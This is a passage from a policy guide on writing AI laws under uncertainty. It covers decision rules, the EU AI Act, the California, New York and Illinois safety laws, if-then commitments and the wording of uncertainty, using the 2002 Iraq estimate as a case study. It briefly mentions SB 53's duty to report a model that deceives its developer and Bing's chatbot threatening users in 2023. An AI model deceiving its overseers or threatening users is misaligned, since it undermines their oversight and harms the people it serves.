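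Scores also contain value judgements. The single loss figure in the example adds harm to the public and costs to companies, so someone had to decide how much cost equals a given amount of harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every scoring system involves such choices and that people should be able to see and challenge them. Staff could put harm and cost in separate tables and leave members to weigh them.

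Sometimes it is better not to add up scores. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) checked whether 133 public documents from five Australian universities gave a usable answer in each of 15 scenarios. The scenarios ranged from students using AI to help with drafting to AI systems acting on their own across a university's computer systems. A case failed if any essential element was missing, such as a person with the authority and criteria to decide, however good the rest of the policy was. Only 20 of the 75 cases had a usable answer, and none of those involved an AI acting autonomously.

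Poudyal coded the cases alone, so another reader might count differently, but the failures are specific enough to repair. In 50 cases the documents said in general terms who was responsible, but without adequate criteria or a process for deciding. Legislators could check a bill the same way, by asking who would have to act in each scenario and whether the bill gives that person the power to do it.

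A stranger defect of minimax regret is that its answer can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose a committee member adds a fourth option to the original table, repealing the reporting duties that AI companies already have. Its loss is −2 (a gain of 2 points) if progress stalls, but very large if progress accelerates. The best result under a stall is now −2 instead of 0, so every other option's regret in that column rises by 2. The adjustable threshold's largest regret rises from 4 to 6, while the fixed threshold's stays at 5. The rule now selects the fixed threshold, though neither threshold has changed and no set of probabilities would make the fixed one best.

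A member who understood this could add an option just to change the result. Lempert and colleagues mention related problems that Savage noticed. People can manipulate the outcome by misreporting the weight they give to different futures, and a view held by one person can count as much as a view held by fifty. Adding an option doesn't change a break-even comparison between two others, so the adjustable threshold still beats waiting when acceleration is more than 36% likely. A committee should still look for more options, because a new one might be better than both.

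The remaining objection is that the worst-case estimate can decide the vote by itself. If someone persuades the committee that the loss from waiting under acceleration would be 1,000 points instead of 12, the break-even probability falls from 36% to 0.4%, and almost any worried senator will vote for the threshold. Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty in arguments about preparing for AGI, which justify almost any precaution when taken to extremes. A disaster that follows from too little preparation is easy to picture, but nobody can count the inventions that too much regulation prevented.

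Leaving out the catastrophe could seriously skew the analysis, as Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The committee can instead ask how much of the loss the rule would prevent. If the threshold would reduce the loss from 1,000 to 5, the case for it is overwhelming even if the catastrophe is unlikely. If it would reduce the loss only to 998, the break-even probability is 67%, higher than in the original example, and the committee should look for a different rule.

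## Turning the results into legal provisions

After a committee has tested its options, staff can decide how firm to make each clause by checking whether the claims behind it are known, uncertain or contested. A known harm can support a fixed duty with a penalty. An uncertain harm calls for clauses that produce evidence and are easy to amend when that evidence arrives. Elected members should decide contested questions, either by an open vote or by starting with a limited, reversible step.

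### Matching the clause to the claim

Sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of real people who never consented to them, suit a fixed rule because nobody seriously disputes that people make them or that the victims suffer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all US states prohibit them. Over half of the states also ban deceptive AI-made election material or require a disclaimer on it, but federal courts have blocked such laws in Hawaii and California because they might deter parody and satire. Election deepfakes just as clearly exist, but people disagree about how much free speech to give up to stop them. A drafter who looked only at the facts would not have foreseen the court rulings.

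For uncertain questions, drafters have several devices besides the adjustable threshold. A reporting duty makes companies disclose what they know. A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule by a set date, and a sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An if-then trigger brings a duty into force when a stated event happens, as Wyden's bill would do with longer unemployment benefits. The bipartisan bill on workforce data would create a reporting duty on the same subject.

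A limited trial can help with a contested question if the two sides' models predict different results, but it can't settle a dispute over values. Curl and Rozenshtein mention that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A legislature that requires "fair" hiring software without defining the term leaves the choice of definition to the software's developers.

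Every device has a price.

| Device | Legal certainty | Democratic control | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duty with a penalty | High, until the technology changes | High: legislators vote on the exact rule | Heavy before the vote, lighter afterwards |
| Reporting duty | High if the law defines what to report | High, though secrecy can keep the results from voters | Companies press for narrow definitions |
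| Adjustable threshold | Lower: a company's duties can change mid-project | Lower, unless legislators can block a change | Continuous, and aimed at one agency |
| Review date | High: nothing changes without a further decision | High | Concentrated around the review |
| Sunset clause | Low as the expiry date approaches | High: legislators must vote again | Heavy: opponents only have to block renewal |
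| If-then trigger | High if anyone can check the event | Mixed: legislators choose the event but not the moment | Moves to whoever measures the event |
| Limited trial or reversible step | Low for anyone planning beyond the trial | High if legislators decide what follows | Participants press to make it permanent |
| Open vote on a value question | High once the law has passed | Highest | Heavy before the vote |

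Legislators should also consider what happens if they fail to act, because a law with a sunset clause then expires, while one with only a review clause stays in force. For example, the Illinois rule that keeps police licence-plate camera data out of public records expires on July 1, 2028. If legislators are too busy or too divided to renew it by then, the public gains access to the data. Drafters should choose the default by asking whether they would regret more keeping an outdated rule or losing a useful one.

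### Europe's adjustable threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can add a model below it. The Commission may consider the model's test results, the size of its training data or its number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to such a model.

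Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

The US Congress could not copy this arrangement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", by which one chamber could cancel an official's decision. To overturn an agency's rule, Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto. Congress could instead limit the agency in advance by statute, for example by letting it move the threshold no more than tenfold in either direction.

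A threshold like this goes out of date quickly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) cites a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computation to train as those of 2023. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times the European one, and at that rate training computation grows tenfold in about 18 months. Over time, models well behind the leaders cross either threshold, while better methods allow developers to build dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold corrects the first problem but makes the second worse. The Commission's power to use other indicators may therefore prove more valuable than its power to change the threshold.

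The 2024 text also has review clauses. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A full evaluation of the Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that, which is slow for this technology.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. They also define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next tier, stating their assumptions. Giving a forecast alongside the scenarios is good practice, but the company decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, so it can choose ones its model will handle safely. Bank supervisors avoid this problem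 in stress tests by supplying the scenarios themselves.

The code makes scenario analysis a task for the companies. The Act does not cite a scenario analysis as the basis for its threshold, amending power or review clauses, and any link to one is inferred after the fact.

### A deadline that moved

The Act set fixed starting dates for its duties on high-risk systems, but complying depended on technical standards that Europe's standards bodies were still writing and might not finish in time. Companies selling AI for uses such as recruitment or credit scoring had to comply from August 2, 2026, and makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices, a year later. Work on the standards fell behind, and in July 2025 a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause.

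That November the Commission proposed what amounted to an if-then trigger. The duties would start a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger but kept the two final dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

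A trigger suited the uncertainty better, because the delay would have lasted only as long as the problem. But companies would not have known when to be ready, and anyone who wanted a longer delay could have lobbied the Commission to withhold its confirmation. The new dates are clear, but companies have now seen one deadline move, and those that prepared on time spent money that less careful competitors saved. Colorado had similarly delayed its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems until at least June 2026, as Curl and Rozenshtein noted in March of that year.

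Again, there is no record that scenario analysis was a reason for the postponement. A drafter who had considered a scenario with late standards could have written the trigger into the original Act, when there was more time to argue about who should control it.

### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the whole system down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. A new state board could have changed which models the law applied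 to.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also said that California must not wait for a catastrophe. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The report appeared in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September.

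SB 53's findings cite the report, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, and the Assembly committee describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Several clauses can be traced directly to the report.

| The experts' advice | The clause in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technology, such as search engines | "Catastrophic risk" excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form |
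| Make companies disclose what they know about risks, as tobacco companies did not | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments; summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence |
| Combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days; members of the public may report them too |
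| Be able to change the threshold's number, and also what it measures | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year |

The influence of scenario analysis is much harder to find. The Assembly committee cites *AI 2027* once, in a footnote about when AGI might arrive, and does not connect it to any clause. The experts argued largely from historical cases such as tobacco, though they also counted modelling and simulation as evidence. In one finding that reads like a scenario, the legislature states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may then be needed. But it attached no trigger to this finding, so the act provides no way to tell when that point has been reached.

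The first yearly review is due by January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology must consider international standards and the views of interested groups. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These last three factors protect legal certainty, and they favour measuring computation because nobody can test what a model can do before it exists. The experts wanted lawmakers to be able to replace that measure, but these factors will make it harder to recommend a replacement.

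An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. To satisfy opponents, legislators replaced that power with recommendations that only the legislature can adopt. This keeps control with elected members, but the old definition stays in force until they act. They also dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final amendments date from September 5, 2025, six days before the committee's hearing, and the committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

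One of the changes made the act a weaker source of evidence. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, now counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model, the incident clause would not require a report until somebody was hurt. Developers must still report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if it harms nobody. When disasters are rare, most of a regulator's evidence comes from near misses, so the law should require developers to report more of them.

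Even the threshold needs careful wording. The committee's analysis describes SB 1047's limit as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, which is a speed. SB 53 correctly uses the total number of operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The sponsor negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

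| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| First official report that can recommend changes to the law | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
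| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Shared definitions let companies prepare one set of documents for all three states, but they also spread mistakes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both have the same gap on stolen weights as California's law.

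New York's most useful addition is in the rulemaking clause, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* reproduces. The office that runs the law may consider requiring further reports, such as information from after an incident. If the first year's reports leave out something important, the office can ask for it without going back to the legislature. An adjustable reporting duty suits an uncertain subject better than a fixed list.

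Illinois added the audits that California and New York had dropped. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. The duty to have a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first audits could concern a framework that Illinois has only just required, although the large developers already need one in California.

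The Daily Herald reported that SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their support is easier to understand given what the audits cover. An auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would deal with that weakness. By July 2028, the state would have to set minimum standards for the frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Officials would review the standards every year in light of new science, technical advances and incidents. The bill leaves officials to define "unreasonable", though how much risk the public should accept is a value question that legislators ought to answer, at least in outline.

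Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 315 cites a scenario analysis. Their drafters mostly adapted California's text, so any connection to scenarios is again inferred after the fact.

### If-then commitments

All three state laws build on promises that AI companies had already made. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer names a dangerous capability and says how it will respond if a model acquires that capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the term in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help.

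This kind of commitment appeals to lawmakers because people who disagree about when, or whether, a capability will arrive can all accept it. Those who think the danger is remote expect the commitment to impose very little burden.

SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one. If it breaks the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose next model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold first. Having to publish a justification might embarrass the company, which offers some protection. A stronger clause would apply raised thresholds only to models whose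 training starts after the change.

Another if-then clause in the state laws concerns federal rules. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, California may let developers follow those instead, and it must withdraw that permission if the federal rules no longer qualify. Illinois has a similar clause but also requires the federal rules to include independent audits. These conditions are fairly easy to check, because a lawyer can compare two texts. It is harder to check whether a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, because somebody has to design a test and judge the result. A company that does both for its own model has a reason to make the test easy to pass. A statute with a capability trigger should therefore specify who runs the test and what happens if the result is unclear.

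### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom's call for a law based on "empirical evidence and science" was part of a wider argument over how much proof legislators should require. In 2024, Li, Narayanan and 15 other researchers wrote that policymakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. Such rules are expensive if policymakers have misjudged the risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever emerging.

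They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Effects on society are hard to study in a laboratory, so researchers neglect some of them. Unprecedented disasters do not appear in the data beforehand. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and that record helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. Technology companies also fund much of the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation.

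The comparison with tobacco is the weakest of these points, because an argument can be sound even if companies have abused it. The undisclosed business ties that Casper and colleagues found among five of the 17 researchers are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it either.

Casper and colleagues' best contribution is the distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because documents, assessments and incident reports give a government the information it lacks.

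This helps make sense of California's two bills. SB 1047 would have banned some releases, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to document and report. Both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's complaint about smaller models also applies to the law he signed. But a badly placed threshold does less damage when it causes unnecessary paperwork than when it keeps a product off the market or lets a dangerous one through.

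It also shows that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Li co-led the California report, and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was one of the report's main authors. The report led to SB 53, the kind of law that Casper and colleagues recommend. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against a list of 15 process measures and found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. SB 53 added at least five more in California: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, documentation of security, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

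Opponents of process rules say that such rules are burdensome and lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work these rules would require. They also argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new information from process rules persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

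The first answer is convincing for companies with revenues above $500 million. New York's experience casts some doubt on the second. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a senator proposed minimum standards in May 2026, before the act had produced any reports. Under that proposal, though, the state would have until July 2028 to write the standards, and its first yearly report is due in January 2028. A legislature that wants to reassure companies could promise not to vote on substantive rules until the first reports are in, except in an emergency.

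Process rules may produce less usable evidence than their supporters hope. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous totals. Few companies train models large enough to be covered, so the totals may be tiny, and independent researchers will learn little from them. Giving vetted researchers confidential access to the reports would help.

Bronwyn Howell challenges the whole approach in an American Enterprise Institute essay that rejects risk management for generative AI. Since nobody can know every outcome in advance, Howell expects some harm while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses of AI, compensation for victims, and insurance.

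One reply to Howell's objection is that process duties do not depend on predicting the outcome. Casper and colleagues call the process duties they propose "risk-agnostic", and a duty to report incidents covers unexpected failures as well as expected ones. The objection is stronger against a rule like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, because a developer could obey that ban only by foreseeing what its model might do.

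Compensation works well for limited harms that a court can trace to someone, such as a faulty medical transcript. It works badly for the disasters that the state laws address, which begin at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer with $500 million in revenue might be unable to pay for such a disaster, and payment cannot undo deaths. Compulsory insurance would cover part of the cost, but insurers normally set premiums from past losses. Because there are almost none here, insurers would need the same incident reports as the regulators.

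## Writing it so that the distinctions survive

Few legislators will read a full scenario analysis before they vote. Most will rely on a summary, a briefing or a headline, and whoever prepares it can drop a caveat without meaning to mislead. The best-documented case concerns weapons rather than AI. A Senate committee later compared the documents and interviewed the people who wrote them.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

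In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Officials wrote it in three weeks instead of the usual several months, and its main conclusions were wrong. They finished it on October 1 and released an unclassified white paper on October 4, and the Senate voted early on October 11.

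The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the major judgments went further than the underlying intelligence. Analysts knew that Iraq had had weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, had lied to inspectors, and was trying to import equipment with both civilian and military uses. They did not know whether Iraq had kept its old weapons or what the equipment was for. They thought Iraq had kept the weapons and was making more, but they stated this as fact, writing that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons".

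Some of the caveats disappeared within the classified document itself. A CIA analyst told the committee that the body of the text contained caveats missing from that sentence, which appeared in the opening "key judgments". Another analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the key judgments.

In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with most agencies about Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and was making at least a limited effort to get one. But it did not think Iraq's activities made "a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might succeed. Much of the disagreement was about aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department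 of Energy's experts considered them poorly suited to that, and INR thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets.

The white paper gave the public a firmer picture.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | The same claim without "we judge", and with possible use against the US homeland added |
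| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Department of Energy, by name, doubts that they are for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Nuclear timetable | INR's dissent | No mention of it |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No mention of the Air Force's view |

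The official in charge told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had asked his staff to avoid the word "we" because nobody had decided which part of the government would publish the paper. He described the change as purely stylistic, but it also removed "we judge" and "we assess", which were the only signs of doubt in several sentences. In the passages the committee printed side by side, "probably" remained every time. A 1998 white paper had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Writers should therefore build the uncertainty into the claim itself, where an editor is less likely to remove it by accident.

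The word "most" was misleading as well. Only four of the agencies involved analysed intelligence from all sources, and they split two to two on the tubes. The majority came from counting two more agencies whose job was to collect intelligence. Officials kept the dissenters' names out of the white paper because they feared showing Iraq which cover story Americans would believe. That concern was reasonable, but the omission kept the public from learning that the government's own nuclear experts doubted the claim about the tubes.

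Nobody knows how many senators read all 92 pages of the classified Iraq estimate. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* reports that 22 said in 2007 that they had. The Washington Post had earlier reported that no more than six had, but the intelligence committee has no record. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that 22 is too high, since it would be embarrassing to admit voting on a war without reading the estimate. Jackson also doubts that reading it would have changed many minds. Bob Graham, who chaired the committee, read it and voted against the war, while Pat Roberts read it and believed that Iraq had the weapons. Better wording would have made it clear to senators that they were voting on a belief, though it would not have made the analysts right.

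### Incredible certitude

Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, argues that policy analysts routinely make firm predictions that their evidence cannot support. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, lists six practices that contribute to this:

- **Conventional certitude:** people generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be.
- **Dueling certitudes:** each side makes a firm prediction from its own assumptions, and the predictions contradict each other.
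- **Conflating science and advocacy:** analysts choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they already wanted.
- **Wishful extrapolation:** analysts apply a finding to new circumstances without good grounds.
- **Illogical certitude:** the conclusion does not follow from the argument.
- **Media overreach:** journalists report a result too early or exaggerate it.

*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds the same habits in the American debate on climate change. The estimate of 100 million lost jobs shows at least two of them, wishful extrapolation and media overreach.

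Manski blames incentives, because the public and the scientific community both reward strong conclusions, and stronger assumptions produce stronger but less credible ones. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost. Its estimates, known as scores, carry great weight in Congress. In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin (2026) cites members who called them the "biggest challenge" for the 2023 farm bill.

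In March 2010 CBO's director wrote to the Speaker of the House that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no margin of error. For the following decade he offered only a "broad range" of between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski sees no reason to express uncertainty only from the eleventh year. The $138 billion was also a small difference between large sums. The insurance provisions were projected to cost $940 billion, so a 15% overrun would have eliminated the saving if nothing else had changed.

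Manski wants CBO to publish a low and a high score for each bill, calculated under different assumptions, and to keep a single figure where budget rules require one. People who have worked in Washington tend to be sceptical. Manski reports in a VoxEU article that former CBO director Douglas Holtz-Eakin expected Congress to be highly displeased. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski answers that most people handle probabilities sensibly when researchers ask them to, and that British departments already had to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

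More seriously, each party can quote whichever end of the range it likes. Staff can limit this by stating next to each figure what would have to be true for it to occur.

A pair of scores, each with its condition attached, is particularly useful for a bill with a trigger, such as Wyden's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the jobless rate jumps and the longer benefits cost $100 billion, and that otherwise they cost nothing (the numbers are invented). The probability-weighted average cost is $10 billion, and the most likely cost is zero. CBO describes its estimates as generally reflecting the middle of the likely outcomes, which here would also be zero. The pair of scores would show senators that they might have to find $100 billion, which none of these single figures does.

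### Ranges and trust

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The gap between 4.5 and 4.3 was small enough to be due to chance. Across all four online experiments combined,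 the range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it, while the verbal statement reduced both.

One of the experiments used migration figures, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on unemployment. Those who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the rate of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

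The comparison between words and numbers is not quite fair, because "somewhat higher or lower" gives a reader less information than a range does. The experiments also concerned past and present facts, whereas lawmakers mostly want to know what AI will do next. And some people do think less of an official who gives a range. In earlier studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Still, the fear of losing trust looks exaggerated, and it is reasonable to trust an uncertain number slightly less.

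Vague hedges do little good. Adding the word "estimated" did not make readers think a figure was any less certain, so they are unlikely to read "an estimated 100 million jobs" as less certain than "100 million jobs".

Readers also paid little attention to the width of a range, and doubling it did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. Policymakers may do the same. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested officials at development bank workshops and found that they gave too little weight to margins of error. A brief should therefore state whether the range includes the break-even point, because if it doesn't, its width makes no difference to the vote.

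### Probability words

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the scientists might have meant. Among those who read the sentences without any help, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. Among those who could click to open the panel's table of definitions, only 6% did. "Very unlikely" is supposed to mean less than 10%, but about half of each group gave a range entirely above 10%.

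In a larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People generally read the panel's probability terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. According to Fordham University, the vast majority thought "very likely" meant around 70%. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the term in every sentence, correct readings of the most extreme terms doubled.

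Such misreadings could change a vote. If staff write "very unlikely" to mean 5% and a senator takes it to mean 20%, the senator will think the expected loss is four times as large.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends giving a numerical range each time a probability term appears and redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. Redefinition alone would not be enough, because definitions based on American usage matched about 40% of readers' interpretations in Britain and Australia, compared with 26% for the panel's own definitions.

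Organisations also define the same word differently. In the scales that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares, "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. An analyst who copies the word from one organisation's report into another's can change its meaning. *Verbal probabilities* explains that many professionals still prefer words to numbers because they worry about false precision. A numerical range such as 60–80% also avoids false precision.

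### Uncertainty and disagreement

Readers seem to mind disagreement among experts more than a stated margin of error. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. The psychologist Michael Smithson had earlier found that people prefer sources that give the same vague estimate over sources that give precise but conflicting ones. A senator with the same preference would rather hear two economists both predict unemployment between 5% and 15% than hear one predict 5% and the other 15%.

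This gives staff a reason to disguise a dispute as a range. In the earlier example of two groups of economists, "a 2–40% chance of mass layoffs" would suggest that everyone is unsure, though each group may be fairly sure of its own figure. Staff should report both figures and explain why they differ, even if readers like that less.

Experts on AI often give estimates that are vague as well as conflicting. When *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* appeared, nobody had studied how people combine such estimates.

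### Rewriting one sentence

"Experts believe that AI is very likely to replace many junior office workers" could come from almost any briefing. The sentence gives no date and doesn't define "many", and a reader can't tell how many experts believe it or why.

A report should give a numerical probability beside words such as "likely", and tie it to an event that somebody could check, such as a 25% fall in US junior office employment before 2031.

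The experts' confidence in a likelihood belongs in a separate sentence from the likelihood itself, because it describes the strength of their evidence. Everyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% chance given for an event in AI may be little more than a guess. The Iraq estimate combined the two by expressing "moderate confidence" that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009, which leaves the reader to guess how likely that was. The intelligence directive ICD 203 now forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It is useful for a drafter to know that confidence is low, because new evidence could then change the number a lot.

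Important dissent should appear in the summary, with the dissenters' names, their reasons and their expertise. Finally, every claim needs its own label, because journalists and speechwriters quote single sentences. With invented groups and figures, the result might read:

> Forecasters disagree about the chance that AI will cut US junior office employment by at least 25% before 2031. Group A puts it at 60–80%, and Group B puts it at 5–15%. The disagreement is over models, since B expects firms to adopt AI slowly. Both groups have low confidence in their figures because there is little data on who uses AI at work.

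This is longer and duller than the original, and a politician may still cut it. Opponents of a rule can also exploit the word "contested". Budescu and colleagues mention critics who used the uncertainty in climate science as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. Putting the known claims first makes that harder, because a critic has to dispute them directly.

Before the brief goes out, staff can remove the labels and ask a colleague who has not seen the analysis to mark each claim as known, uncertain or contested. Any claim the colleague puts in the wrong category needs rewriting.

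### A model briefing page

This outline is for a senator considering Wyden's bill. The percentages under "Uncertain" are invented to show the format.

**Question (December 2026): Is AI making it harder for young Americans to find a first job, and should Congress help them?**

**Known**

- Known: By October 2026, researchers had found no clear effect of AI on total US employment.
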